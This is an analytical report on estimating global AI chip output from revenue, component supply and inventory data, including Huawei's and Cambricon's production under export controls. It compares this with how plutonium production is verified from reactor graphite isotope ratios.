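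Each of these inputs is uncertain. For the seventh-generation TPU, Epoch AI's central price is $12,000, two outside reports give $12,000 and $13,000, and a third gives $8,000. At the lowest price, the same revenue would imply 50 per cent more chips than at Epoch AI's price. The assumed mix of models also affects the estimates. In January 2026 Epoch AI revised its assumptions about when Google moved from one generation to the next and about Broadcom's margins. This raised the estimated number of TPUs by only 5 per cent but their estimated computing capacity by 36 per cent. Google publishes no unit count against which to check the revision.

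AMD's accounts have a similar gap because they combine revenue from AI chips and ordinary server processors, and AMD rarely says how much comes from each. Epoch AI could only estimate that AI chips made up 25 to 40 per cent of AMD's data-centre revenue in the second quarter of 2025.

### Estimating the supply of components

The component method starts further up the supply chain. TSMC reports how much of its wafer revenue comes from each generation of manufacturing process, such as "3-nanometre". Epoch AI divides that revenue by an estimated price per wafer. TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3-nanometre wafers in the last quarter of 2025. At $20,000 each, that is about 400,000 wafers. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC has 90 per cent of the world's capacity for such advanced wafers, which gives a global total of about 445,000.

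Epoch AI's figures for TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers are higher than SemiAnalysis's in every quarter of 2025, by 13 per cent in the first, 6 per cent in the second, 11 per cent in the third and 4 per cent in the fourth. Epoch AI suspects the gap arises because it assumes a fixed price of $20,000 per wafer, while the real average changes as customers order different versions of the process. To match SemiAnalysis's figures, the average price would have to be about $22,700 in the first quarter and $20,800 in the fourth. The first-quarter price is above the top of Epoch AI's own price range, so price may not be the whole explanation.

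TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI uses industry reports. These estimate that the CoWoS lines could handle 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that capacity grew steadily in between.

Epoch AI estimates total sales of memory stacks (HBM) by dividing one supplier's sales by its estimated market share. It checks the results against annual market totals from the memory maker Micron, about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. Epoch AI has more confidence in the annual totals than in the figure for any single quarter.

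To compare this supply with AI chips, an analyst must know how many parts each chip needs and how many are wasted. The imagined order of 100,000 chips needed 4,000 wafers and 800,000 memory stacks. When a chip fails during packaging, the dies and memory already attached to it are lost. If 5 per cent of chips failed this way, 100,000 working chips would require about 4,210 wafers and 842,000 stacks. Companies seldom publish their yields, the share of chips that work, so Epoch AI uses a range for each one.

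The comparison must also account for production lags. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finishes the wafers about ten weeks before the designer sells the chip, and that packaging, when the memory is attached, starts about eight weeks before the sale. It therefore assigns 77 per cent of the wafers for one quarter's chips to the previous quarter, along with two-thirds of the packaging and memory. When supply is growing quickly, ignoring these lags makes the AI companies' share look too small. For chips sold in the last quarter of 2025, the relevant supply of HBM was about $10.1 billion, compared with the $11.2 billion that suppliers sold in that quarter.

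The estimated shares also depend on the assumptions used. The figures quoted earlier for the four American designers, about 12 per cent of advanced logic and over 90 per cent of CoWoS, come from a shorter account by Epoch AI that uses a 16-week lag for wafers. The detailed methodology uses a ten-week lag and gives about 10 and 87 per cent. The lag explains only part of the difference, because the two also treat unfinished stock differently.

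### Why components mainly give a ceiling

The component data may look like a second, separate count of AI chips, but much of the calculation starts from the first count.

| Part of the calculation | Main evidence | Uses the earlier chip estimates? |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer supply | TSMC's revenue and wafer prices | No |
| Packaging supply | Industry reports of capacity | No |
| Memory supply | Memory makers' sales and market shares | No |
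| Parts per chip and yields | Specifications and analysts' estimates | No |
| Number of chips made | Epoch AI's sales dataset, adjusted for stock | Yes |
| Each designer's share of supply | All of the above | Yes |

If Epoch AI has overestimated Nvidia's sales, it will also overestimate how much packaging and memory Nvidia used. Comparing these estimates with the independent supply figures can reveal the error only if the estimated chips would have needed more packaging or memory than existed.

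In 2025 the four designers used about 87 per cent of the packaging capacity that Epoch AI estimates was available. If the capacity estimate is right, they could have made at most about 15 per cent more chips of the same kinds. The supply figures set no comparable lower limit, because packaging lines can stand idle and companies can store memory or use it in other chips.

The Blackwell undercount was small enough to fit under the ceiling set by memory supply. The missing 460,000 chips would have needed roughly $1.3 billion to $2 billion of memory at Epoch AI's working price of $15 per gigabyte, and about $3.5 billion of the 2025 HBM supply was not assigned to any of the four designers. An analyst with only the memory data would therefore have had no reason to think that any Blackwell chips were missing.

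The ceiling also depends heavily on which chips the parts went into. Nvidia's B300, a later Blackwell model, has 288 gigabytes of HBM, while an H200 has 141. At $15 per gigabyte, $35 billion would buy enough memory for about 8 million B300s or more than 16 million H200s. An analyst who does not know the mix cannot get a precise chip count from memory sales, even with an exact sales figure.

Component data revealed a large movement of parts in late 2024 that no count of American chip sales could have shown. In the last quarter of that year, Epoch AI could not assign 36 per cent of HBM supply, or about $2.65 billion, to the four designers. Chinese companies were reportedly stockpiling memory before American export restrictions took effect that December. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung sent them about 7 million stacks in that month alone, which Epoch AI values at $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion.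 The unassigned share fell to 15 per cent in the next quarter.

Other analysts' figures provide a check on Epoch AI's estimates of packaging demand. JP Morgan estimated that Nvidia used 192,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, close to Epoch AI's 187,000. For Google in 2025, it estimated 96,000, compared with Epoch AI's 81,000, but JP Morgan's figure covers all of Broadcom's demand and may include other customers. The agreement is encouraging, but JP Morgan does not publish its method, and it and Epoch AI may have relied on the same industry reports.

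### Chips made but not sold

A chip counts toward revenue only when the company sells it, so a revenue-based estimate misses finished chips still in storage. According to a Reuters report used by Epoch AI, Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025, probably intended for Chinese customers once export approvals came through. That equals more than a sixth of the Hopper chips in Huang's sales figure.

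Company accounts give some evidence of this stock. In January 2026 Nvidia reported $21.4 billion of inventory, of which $3.8 billion was raw materials, $8.8 billion unfinished products and $8.8 billion finished ones. Accounting rules require companies to value inventory at the cost of making it, which for an AI chip is far below the selling price. Epoch AI estimates that an H200 costs $3,480 to make, so 700,000 of them would account for about $2.4 billion of the finished stock. Dividing that amount by a selling price of $25,000 would give fewer than 100,000 chips.

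Export rules left Nvidia with unsold H20s in April 2025. Besides the combined charge described earlier, Nvidia reported a $1.9 billion write-down for H20 inventory alone. Epoch AI divided this by the estimated production cost per chip and got 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which matches independent reports. This is one of the better checks on the component method because the calculation relies on production cost and requires no H20 sales data.

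Most inventory is harder to interpret. Nvidia does not say which products its inventory contains, so Epoch AI assumes that data-centre chips account for 70 to 80 per cent of it, the same as their share of revenue. For unfinished chips, Epoch AI must also guess how many have already received their memory. Some chips could be counted twice, since a chip in storage in January may appear in sales by April. Google's and Amazon's chips may be waiting at a manufacturing partner and not appear in the companies' own inventories.

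### The estimates in late 2026

There is little sign so far that the method itself has become more accurate. The Trainium2 error disappeared only because Epoch AI now uses Amazon's own figure. For Nvidia, the Hopper estimate partly reflects an adjustment to Huang's statement, and the 15 per cent Blackwell gap remains. Epoch AI's estimate of total computing capacity has grown from more than 15 million H100-equivalents in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* to about 20 million in its later methodology. The original Trainium2 error was equivalent to only about 0.7 million H100s, because each Trainium2 has about two-thirds of an H100's capacity.

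Huang's unit figures also cover a shrinking part of Nvidia's sales. Nvidia earned about $309 billion from data centres between February 2022 and October 2025, when those figures stop, and about $334 billion in the next four quarters. The $334 billion total combines Nvidia's latest results, including $107.6 billion for the quarter ending in October 2026, with its earlier releases and the annual figure in EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Data Center Revenue Reached $193.7 Billion in Fiscal 2026* (2026).

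By a rough calculation, Nvidia sold between 1.7 million and 2.2 million chips in the latest quarter. This assumes that compute was still 80 per cent of data-centre revenue, as it was in the quarter ending in April 2026, and that every chip sold for between $38,000 and $49,000, Epoch AI's range for the B300 in rack systems. The uncertainty of half a million chips is slightly larger than the whole Blackwell error up to October 2025.

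Neither assumption is reliable. Networking revenue tripled in the year to April 2026, so the compute share may have changed. Nvidia's new customer categories don't help an analyst separate chips from networking. *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (secwatch.observer, 2026) gives only $60.1 billion for large cloud and internet companies and $47.5 billion for everyone else. Nvidia has also begun shipping Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, and analysts will have to estimate its price.

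The mix of chip models is uncertain too. In April 2026 the market research firm TrendForce (2026) cut its forecast of Rubin's share of Nvidia's high-end chip shipments that year from 29 to 22 per cent. It expected Blackwell to make up more than 70 per cent and Hopper 7 per cent.

Reported revenue may need correction. American securities regulators are investigating Nvidia's accounting, according to press reports summarised in Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*. The inquiry is at an early stage, its precise focus is unclear, and it may end without charges. If Nvidia had to restate its revenue, Epoch AI would have to revise its chip counts too. Sales figures from TSMC and the memory makers would then be a useful check, because they come from other companies' accounts.

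## Chips made and used inside one country

If a state designed, made and bought its own AI chips, outsiders could no longer check its figures against foreign suppliers' accounts. China is the closest example, although its chips have so far relied heavily on foreign parts.

### How many chips Huawei made in 2025

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series, and SMIC, the country's leading foundry, makes dies for them. Huawei does not regularly publish production figures, so outsiders have to estimate them.

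In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei would be able to make just 200,000 Ascend chips that year (Bloomberg Law, *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025*, 2025). Analysts' figures are about four times as high. Epoch AI cites an estimate of 700,000 from Bernstein, an investment research firm. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues forecast 805,000 in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (SemiAnalysis, 2025). The market research firm IDC later put Huawei's shipments at about 812,000 (Khaleej Times, *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*, 2026).

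Epoch AI's own estimate is 800,000, but it mostly follows SemiAnalysis, so the agreement between them is weak evidence that either is right.

Part of the gap may come from differences in what the figures cover. *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* quotes Kessler's full sentence, which was about "production capacity". A company with stockpiled parts can ship more chips than it has the capacity to make. Epoch AI suggests that the official figure may include only chips from an entirely Chinese supply chain.

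That would explain why the official figure is lower, but not why it is 200,000. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for about a million of Huawei's newer 910C chips and almost half a million of the older 910B. Chinese companies had hardly begun to ship HBM. On that forecast, the number of chips with Chinese dies would be far above 200,000, and the number that also had Chinese HBM would be close to zero.

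The disagreement makes little difference to the world total. Epoch AI's conversion puts 600,000 Ascends at about 400,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 4 per cent of what the main designers sold in 2025. The disagreement matters much more for export policy. In a letter to the US Commerce Secretary, the House Select Committee on China (2025) cited a press report that the White House had considered estimates of Huawei's capacity before approving sales of Nvidia's H200 to China.

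### Foreign dies and memory

Huawei's chips are the best evidence of where their parts came from. In 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, took apart a 910B and found a die from TSMC, which US rules bar from making chips for Huawei. The die matched a design that TSMC had produced for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million matching dies and that they had probably ended up with Huawei. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo, which denied any business relationship with Huawei.

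TSMC said that it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020. Its order book could have supported that statement, because the customer named on the order was Sophgo. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* points out that a foundry cannot tell from a design who developed it or who will use it. But a die with tens of billions of transistors was an unusual order from a little-known company affiliated with a bitcoin-mining hardware designer. TSMC later investigated internally and stopped working with another customer, PowerAIR of Singapore.

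An investigator with access to TSMC's records before the teardown would probably have found the right number of dies but attributed them to the wrong customer, Sophgo. That error would not have affected a count of China's chips, because Sophgo is also Chinese, but it would have if the order had come through a company in Singapore.

SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* estimates the number of TSMC dies at 2.9 million, enough for 800,000 910Bs, with one die each, and 1.05 million 910Cs, with two. Epoch AI's figures for 2024 and SemiAnalysis's for 2025 imply that Huawei needed about 2 million dies over the two years, or 2.5 million if a fifth of the chips failed in packaging. TSMC's dies could therefore have supplied every Ascend in those estimates, even though SMIC was also making dies.

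Huawei also used foreign memory. Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights later found TSMC dies and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in several 910Cs. Patel and colleagues estimate that China had obtained 13 million foreign HBM stacks, including those it stockpiled in late 2024. At eight stacks per chip, that is enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs.

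Some foreign memory allegedly kept arriving through two Samsung distributors, CoAsia and Faraday. Both publish their revenue every month, and analysts noticed sharp increases. In its later study of Huawei, Epoch AI assumes that revenue above the usual level came from smuggled memory, and converts it to a quantity at $15 per gigabyte. It calls the result highly speculative, and ordinary sales could account for some of the increase. But the method shows how researchers can use a foreign company's routine filings to learn something about an unlisted Chinese one.

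### What Cambricon publishes

Cambricon also designs AI chips in China, has SMIC make them and is under American trade restrictions. Yet its annual report for 2025, *2025年年度报告* (2026), states that the company produced 127,673 chips and boards and sold 117,436. These totals cover all its products, including small "edge" chips for devices outside data centres. Epoch AI removes the edge chips as follows.

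| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All chips produced in 2024 | 127,673 ÷ 5.0984, because production rose 409.84 per cent in 2025 | 25,042 |
| All chips sold in 2024 | 117,436 ÷ 3.0157, because sales rose 201.57 per cent | About 38,940 |
| Edge chips sold in 2024 | 38,940 − 25,042 | About 13,900 |
| Average price of an edge chip | 6.54 million yuan of edge revenue ÷ 13,900 | About 470 yuan |
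| Edge chips sold in 2025 | 3.39 million yuan ÷ 470 | About 7,200 |
| AI chips sold in 2025 | 117,436 − 7,200 | About 110,200 |

The third step is the weakest. It assumes that every chip Cambricon produced in 2024 was an AI chip and was sold that year. Outside estimates of 25,000 to 26,000 AI chips support this, and an error would change the result little. If edge chips cost half as much as Epoch AI thinks, there would be twice as many of them, but the number of AI chips would fall only to about 103,000.

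In the same table, Cambricon has 857,057 units in stock at the end of 2025, more than Huawei's whole output that year on most estimates. Counting them all as current AI chips would be a far bigger mistake. Cambricon's data-centre products cost it about 26,000 yuan for each AI chip sold, so that many would have cost more than 22 billion yuan, but its entire inventory was worth 4.9 billion. Most of the units must be cheap chips, or old ones that Cambricon has written down.

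Cambricon's published totals do not quite balance either. The company produced 10,237 more units than it sold, but its stock grew by only about 5,400 units, or 0.63 per cent. The other 4,900 or so may have gone into testing or scrap. The table does not account for them, so even a company's own count can leave nearly 4 per cent of a year's production unexplained.

IDC's estimate for Cambricon, about 116,000, is very close to the company's sales figure. Cambricon published its report in March 2026, and IDC's figures appeared in the press in April. IDC may have used the report, so the match doesn't necessarily make its Huawei estimate more credible.

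Cambricon reports selling 1.70 billion yuan to its largest customer and buying 4.20 billion yuan from its largest supplier, but it withholds both names, which an investigator would want. Its accounts do show that it was preparing to make many more chips. It bought about 7.6 billion yuan of supplies in a year when its cost of sales was 2.9 billion yuan, and its inventory nearly tripled, mainly because of raw materials.

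Huawei and Cambricon disclose different amounts more because of ownership than nationality. Cambricon is listed in Shanghai and must publish an annual report. Huawei is not listed and has more choice over what it reveals. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) reports that Huawei has announced yearly upgrades to its Ascend chips through 2029. In autumn 2026 its chairman, Eric Xu, said that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). That claim helps Huawei's marketing but doesn't include the number of chips sold. Cambricon is more open about unit sales than either Huawei or Nvidia.

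### Estimates for 2026

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's output to fall in 2026 as it ran out of foreign memory. They thought CXMT, China's largest memory maker, would produce about 2 million HBM stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Epoch AI's newer estimate for Huawei is 1.5 million chips, broken down by the likely source of their memory.

| Chip | Likely memory | Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 |
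|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory of a type CXMT makes in volume | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The earlier forecast is close to Epoch AI's figure for chips with Chinese HBM. It was too low for total output mainly because Huawei designed a chip that did not need HBM. Patel and colleagues had considered this possibility but thought slower memory was unsuitable for the leading AI models. The supply of a component sets a ceiling on output only if the producer cannot do without that component, and a country under export controls has a strong reason to find substitutes.

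The figure for Chinese HBM is in doubt. Epoch AI relies on a SemiAnalysis estimate that CXMT would increase its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026, and assumes that Huawei gets three-quarters of the output. But Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, wrote in late November that no Chinese maker yet had HBM in volume and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without a named source. If so, Huawei may have made fewer than 240,000 of these chips, or some may contain foreign memory.

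Forecasts for the whole Chinese industry are also hard to compare. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* predicts shipments of 2.123 million high-end chips in 2026, an increase of 136 per cent. That implies about 900,000 in 2025, whereas IDC counted 1.65 million Chinese AI cards. A narrower definition may explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. If Huawei shipped 812,000 of the 900,000, fewer than 90,000 would be left for all other companies, but Cambricon alone sold about 110,000.

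Wafer capacity gives an even looser limit than memory. Patel and colleagues conservatively estimate that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. The number of chips this could produce depends on yield, which falls steeply as dies get larger. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone die with a 70 per cent yield. At the same defect density, the yield of a larger die would be 0.7 raised to the power of its area divided by 137. This gives 18 per cent for a die the size of the 910C's (about 665 square millimetres) and 35 per cent for a die the size of the 950's (about 400 square millimetres).

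Roughly 143 dies of the smaller size fit on a wafer, so about 50 would work. Huawei would then need 60,000 wafers to make 1.5 million chips with two dies each, which is one month of SMIC's estimated 2026 capacity. The 70 per cent yield is only an assumption, but wafer capacity would not limit Huawei even if the true yields were several times worse.

### If the whole chain were domestic and military

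Even if China no longer needed foreign dies or memory, and a military agency bought chips from state-owned plants that published nothing, outsiders could still look for the equipment, materials, buildings, electricity and people the plants needed.

Companies that sell machines to foreign chipmakers have records of the sales. In February 2026 the American toolmaker Applied Materials agreed to a penalty of more than $252 million over 56 unlawful shipments to SMIC, worth about $126 million, according to Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026). Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei spent almost nothing on chipmaking equipment in 2022 but $7.3 billion in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer that year.

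Here too, listed companies disclose more than private ones. Besi, which makes machines for bonding dies together, reports its Chinese revenue every quarter, and Epoch AI used those reports to find that China's share of its sales rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the fourth quarter. EV Group, another maker of bonding machines, is privately owned and publishes no accounts. Machine sales show only what a plant might be able to make, and there will be less of this evidence as Chinese toolmakers replace foreign ones.

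Chemicals and other materials could be more revealing, because a plant uses them up and has to buy more. SemiAnalysis reports that SMIC and CXMT still receive significant volumes of these materials from sole foreign suppliers. But a state that expected to lose access could stockpile them, as China did with memory.

New plants are large enough to appear in satellite images, and their electricity use could indicate whether they are running. They also need experienced staff. CXMT has recruited engineers from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, and people who change employers may talk to former colleagues or foreign governments.

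Outsiders have used much the same kinds of evidence to look for secret nuclear plants. Baker lists satellites, human sources, shared intelligence and procurement records. Early inspections missed the secret plants of some weapons programmes, but Baker finds that all of these programmes were discovered or abandoned before they produced a weapon. Finding a chip plant may be no harder than finding a reactor.

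An outsider who can estimate the heat a reactor releases can put a rough limit on the plutonium it has made, because plutonium output depends on the reactor's power. A chip plant's output is harder to work out from its energy use, because the plant can use the same machines and similar amounts of electricity to make phone processors or AI chips. In this respect, a chip plant is more like an enrichment plant than a reactor.

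The main reason to treat such a chip programme like a nuclear one is that a single government could instruct everyone involved, and there would be no foreign invoices to check their claims against. With the imagined order for 100,000 chips, foreign companies' books could expose a lie. Estimates of Huawei's output already differ by a factor of four, even though analysts have had foreign suppliers' records and chips to take apart. Without that evidence, the range would probably be wider.

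However, AI chips are useful only in large numbers. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of them, whereas a few kilograms of plutonium are enough for a weapon. Large-scale production also helps manufacturers improve their yields. Huawei plans to test vertically stacked dies in several generations of phone chips, which sell in the tens of millions, before using them in Ascends. A government that cut its military plants off from the commercial industry would give up much of this experience. Commercial chips are also easier to study. TechInsights could obtain several 910Cs and take them apart, but nobody can buy a sample of another country's weapons plutonium.

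Commercial scale makes it very hard to hide a country's AI chip industry or its rough size, but it makes a small military batch easier to hide. If SMIC made 50,000 extra chips for the army, they would add about 3 per cent to Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei in 2026, far less than the differences between analysts' estimates. At the yields in the example above, the dies would take about 2,000 wafers, or one day of SMIC's advanced capacity.

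## The physical trace that reactors leave and chips do not

A government that controls every record of its plutonium production has less control over the physical evidence in its reactors. A running reactor changes atoms in its structure, and scientists can measure those changes decades later.

### From trace elements to a plutonium total

Most reactors built to make plutonium have a graphite core, which slows neutrons so that uranium absorbs them more easily. A thousand or more fuel channels run through the graphite. Operators regularly replace the fuel to extract its plutonium, but the main graphite blocks normally stay in place for the reactor's life.

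Even highly purified graphite contains traces of other elements, such as titanium, boron and calcium. When an atom of one of these elements absorbs a neutron, it turns into another isotope or another element. The amount of a single isotope is hard to interpret because the original amount of the element may be unknown. *A Graphite Isotope Ratio Method Primer* (Gesh, 2004) explains that scientists avoid this problem by measuring the ratio of two isotopes of the same element. New graphite has the natural ratio, so the change in the ratio shows how many neutrons have passed through.

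For low fluences, Fetter gives a simple approximation:

**R ≈ σ × Φ, so Φ ≈ R ÷ σ**

Φ is the fluence, in neutrons per square centimetre. R is the number of new atoms for each original atom. σ is the cross-section, a measure of how readily the original atom absorbs a neutron.

Suppose a graphite sample contains 4.1 atoms of calcium-41, which barely exists in nature, for every 10,000 atoms of calcium-40 it started with. The cross-section of calcium-40 is 4.1 × 10⁻²⁵ square centimetres. Dividing the ratio, 4.1 × 10⁻⁴, by this cross-section gives a fluence of 10²¹ neutrons per square centimetre. A typical graphite reactor would take a little over three years at full power to reach that fluence.

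The approximation fails at high fluences because the new atoms start absorbing neutrons too. At 10²³ neutrons per square centimetre, Fetter's full equation gives an R of 0.033, while the approximation gives 0.041. An analyst who measured 0.033 and used the approximation would underestimate the fluence by about a fifth.

To convert fluence to plutonium, analysts simulate a reactor's fuel channel and the graphite around it, and calculate how much plutonium the fuel would have made by the time the graphite reached the measured ratio. Gesh illustrates this with BEPO, a British experimental reactor. Boron and uranium ratios at one point in the core implied a fluence of about 10²¹. The fuel at that point had made about 0.16 grams of plutonium per centimetre of length.

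The reactor's total is the sum over the whole core:

**M = sum of (p × L)**

M is the total plutonium made in a stretch of fuel channel of length L, and p is the plutonium made per centimetre, both counted across every load of fuel that has been there. A six-metre channel that made 0.16 grams per centimetre along its whole length would have made 96 grams. In practice, fewer neutrons reach the ends, so less plutonium is made there. If output fell from 0.16 grams per centimetre at the middle to zero at both ends along a cosine curve, a common approximation, the channel would have made about 61 grams.

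Output also falls towards the outer channels, so analysts sample many places and fit a smooth three-dimensional map to the results. Heasler, Burr and colleagues (2006), in *Estimation procedures and error analysis for inferring the total plutonium*, use a computer model to predict the map's general shape and then adjust it to match the measurements.

### The simpler estimate from reactor power

Analysts can also estimate plutonium production without touching the reactor, by applying the rule of one gram per megawatt-day to its power history. *Antineutrino reactor safeguards* (Christensen, Huber and Jaffke, 2013) provides figures to test this on North Korea's main plutonium reactor, at Yongbyon. In one scenario, the reactor's first load of fuel, about 50 tons of uranium, released 178 megawatt-days of heat per ton, or 8,900 in total. The rule gives 8.9 kilograms of plutonium, compared with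 8.83 from a detailed simulation.

The rule is less accurate for fuel that stays in the reactor longer, because some of the plutonium splits before the operators remove the fuel. For a later load that released 648 megawatt-days per ton, the rule gives 32.4 kilograms of plutonium and the simulation gives 27.7.

A larger problem is that the power and the number of days usually come from the operator. Christensen and colleagues think that almost all the uncertainty about North Korea's output depends on whether the recorded power history is complete. The same problem affects estimates for Russia, which has never published its total. Wood, Reid and colleagues (2002) write in *Establishing Confident Accounting for Russian Weapons Plutonium* that any honest estimate from Russian power histories would have an error of tens of tons. Russia upgraded its reactors in stages, often to several times their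 original power, and outsiders do not know exactly when. The Russian expert Anatoli Diakov published totals of 125 and 150 tons within a few weeks of each other, and later stood by the lower one.

An estimate from fluence does not require a complete power history. If an operator secretly irradiated an extra load of fuel, the neutrons would have passed through the same graphite and changed its isotope ratios.

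### How accurate the graphite method is

The main test took place between 1995 and 1997 at Trawsfynydd, a commercial nuclear power station in Wales. American scientists took 90 graphite samples from one of its reactors. The operator gave them the reactor's design and operating history but withheld its plutonium figures. The scientists estimated from titanium isotopes that the reactor had made 3.63 tons of plutonium, with a standard error of 5.2 per cent. The estimate was within 0.3 per cent of the operator's figure.

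The match is impressive, but 0.3 per cent is not a realistic guide to the method's accuracy. The samples contained so little titanium that the scientists needed special statistical techniques to correct a bias in the measurements. If the true standard error were 5.2 per cent, a result this close would happen by chance only about once in twenty attempts. The method may be more accurate than its stated error suggests, but a single test cannot show by how much.

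The other published figures are mostly calculations about what the method should achieve.

| Source | Conditions | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Fetter | General judgement, with design and operating records available | About 10 per cent |
| Wood and colleagues | One reactor, 30 samples, little known about its operation | About 7 per cent |
| Wood and colleagues | One reactor, operating conditions fairly well known | 2.55 per cent |
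| Wood and colleagues | Total for 13 Russian reactors, each with an independent 5 per cent error | About 1.4 per cent |

The 1.4 per cent figure is probably too optimistic because it assumes that overestimates at some reactors would cancel underestimates at others. In the 2.55 per cent calculation, nearly all the error comes from uncertainty in the cross-sections. If analysts used the same cross-sections for similar reactors, they would probably make the same error at each one, and these errors would not cancel. The error for the Russian total could then be nearer 2.4 per cent, or about 3 tons out of 125. That is enough for at least 750 warheads at 4 kilograms each, but it would still be a great improvement on an error of tens of tons.

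Even a perfect production figure would not give the exact amount of separated plutonium. Experience at Hanford, the main American production site, suggests that reprocessing recovers 95 to 99 per cent of the plutonium in spent fuel. Wood and colleagues put the resulting uncertainty at 1 to 2 per cent of total production and consider it extremely difficult to reduce.

The method also needs some operating information to reach its best accuracy, so graphite and records are most useful together. Jung and Göttsche (2022), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Plutonium Production Estimates Based on the Isotope Ratio Method*, found that gaps in a reactor's history can significantly affect the estimate and could make it hard to compare with a state's declaration.

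### Four useful properties

Each load of fuel adds to the fluence recorded in the graphite, so measuring the graphite at the end can give a total for the reactor's whole life. That total doesn't show when the plutonium was made. Some reactors also produced tritium, a form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons, and the two products can't be told apart from fluence alone.

The trace also stays in the reactor. Even if a state ships its plutonium abroad or puts it in warheads, the graphite still contains evidence of how much the reactor made. Russian operators replaced the graphite liners of their fuel channels, but the liners are only about a centimetre thick, and inspectors can sample the permanent blocks behind them.

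The isotopic trace in a reactor's graphite lasts for decades because titanium-48 and titanium-49 are stable, and calcium-41 has a half-life of about 100,000 years. Accidents can still damage this evidence. Several Russian reactors leaked cooling water into the graphite, which may have introduced new impurities with natural isotope ratios. Dismantling a core does not change the ratios, but it makes the reactor's total plutonium production much harder to calculate if nobody records where each block came from.

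Finally, the trace is hard to falsify because, as Gesh points out, only neutrons can produce the isotope changes the method relies on. A state could destroy the graphite or refuse access to it, but it could not easily make the graphite match a false production history.

### North Korea's declaration in 1992

Physical evidence has already exposed one incomplete plutonium declaration, although the evidence came from waste, not graphite. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, from damaged fuel rods. It declared 84 grams and showed the material to inspectors.

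The inspectors found that 2.4 per cent of this plutonium was plutonium-240. This isotope forms when plutonium-239 absorbs another neutron, so its share rises as fuel spends longer in the reactor. Plutonium left in the waste from the same operation should have had almost the same composition. But according to Göttsche, about 2.25 per cent of the plutonium in the waste samples was plutonium-240. The IAEA concluded that North Korea had separated kilograms of additional plutonium.

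The discrepancy could show that the declaration was incomplete, but not how much plutonium was missing from it. Christensen and colleagues report that the samples pointed to at least three rounds of reprocessing, in 1989, 1990 and 1991, and that the undeclared plutonium might have been as much as 14 kilograms. The IAEA wanted to sample more waste, but North Korea did not allow the inspections. Waste is also easier to hide than a reactor core.

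Inspectors had another chance in 1994, when North Korea unloaded the reactor. By measuring about 300 of the 8,000 fuel rods, they could have worked out whether the core had been in use since 1986 or had replaced an earlier one, but they needed to know where each rod had been in the core. They could not find out because the operators unloaded the rods too fast and apparently mixed them up deliberately.

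The graphite remained in the reactor, and measuring it might still show whether there was an undeclared first load of fuel. Christensen and colleagues estimate that three later loads produced 27.7, 14.6 and 12.3 kilograms of plutonium. A first load that produced 8.8 kilograms would raise the total by 16 per cent, from 54.6 to 63.4 kilograms. A method with a 5 per cent error could probably detect this increase, but one with a 10 per cent error might not. Any plutonium the reactor has made since would make the first load harder to detect.

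### Looking for a similar trace in chips

Chip production has no established equivalent of neutron fluence. The table compares the nearest candidates.

| Evidence | Accumulates with output? | Stays in the producing equipment? | Lasts for decades? | Hard to falsify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutron fluence in graphite | Yes | Yes, if the core survives | Yes | Yes |
| Electronic chip identifier | No | No, it leaves with the chip | Yes, if the chip survives | Yes |
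| Transistor ageing | No, it reflects use | No | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Factory logs | Yes | No, but the factory usually keeps them | Only if someone preserves them | No |
| Residues in chipmaking machines | Unproven | Possibly | Unknown | Unknown |

An electronic chip identifier is a number that the factory permanently writes into a die, usually by blowing microscopic fuses. It often encodes the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on it. Cankaya explains in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* that an inspector can read the number through test pins on the circuit board, without opening the chip's package. Someone could corrupt the number by blowing more fuses, but could not restore a blown one. To write a number of their choice, they would have to open the package, rebuild part of the circuit with an ion beam and reseal the package. Doing this to thousands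 of chips without leaving signs would be very difficult.

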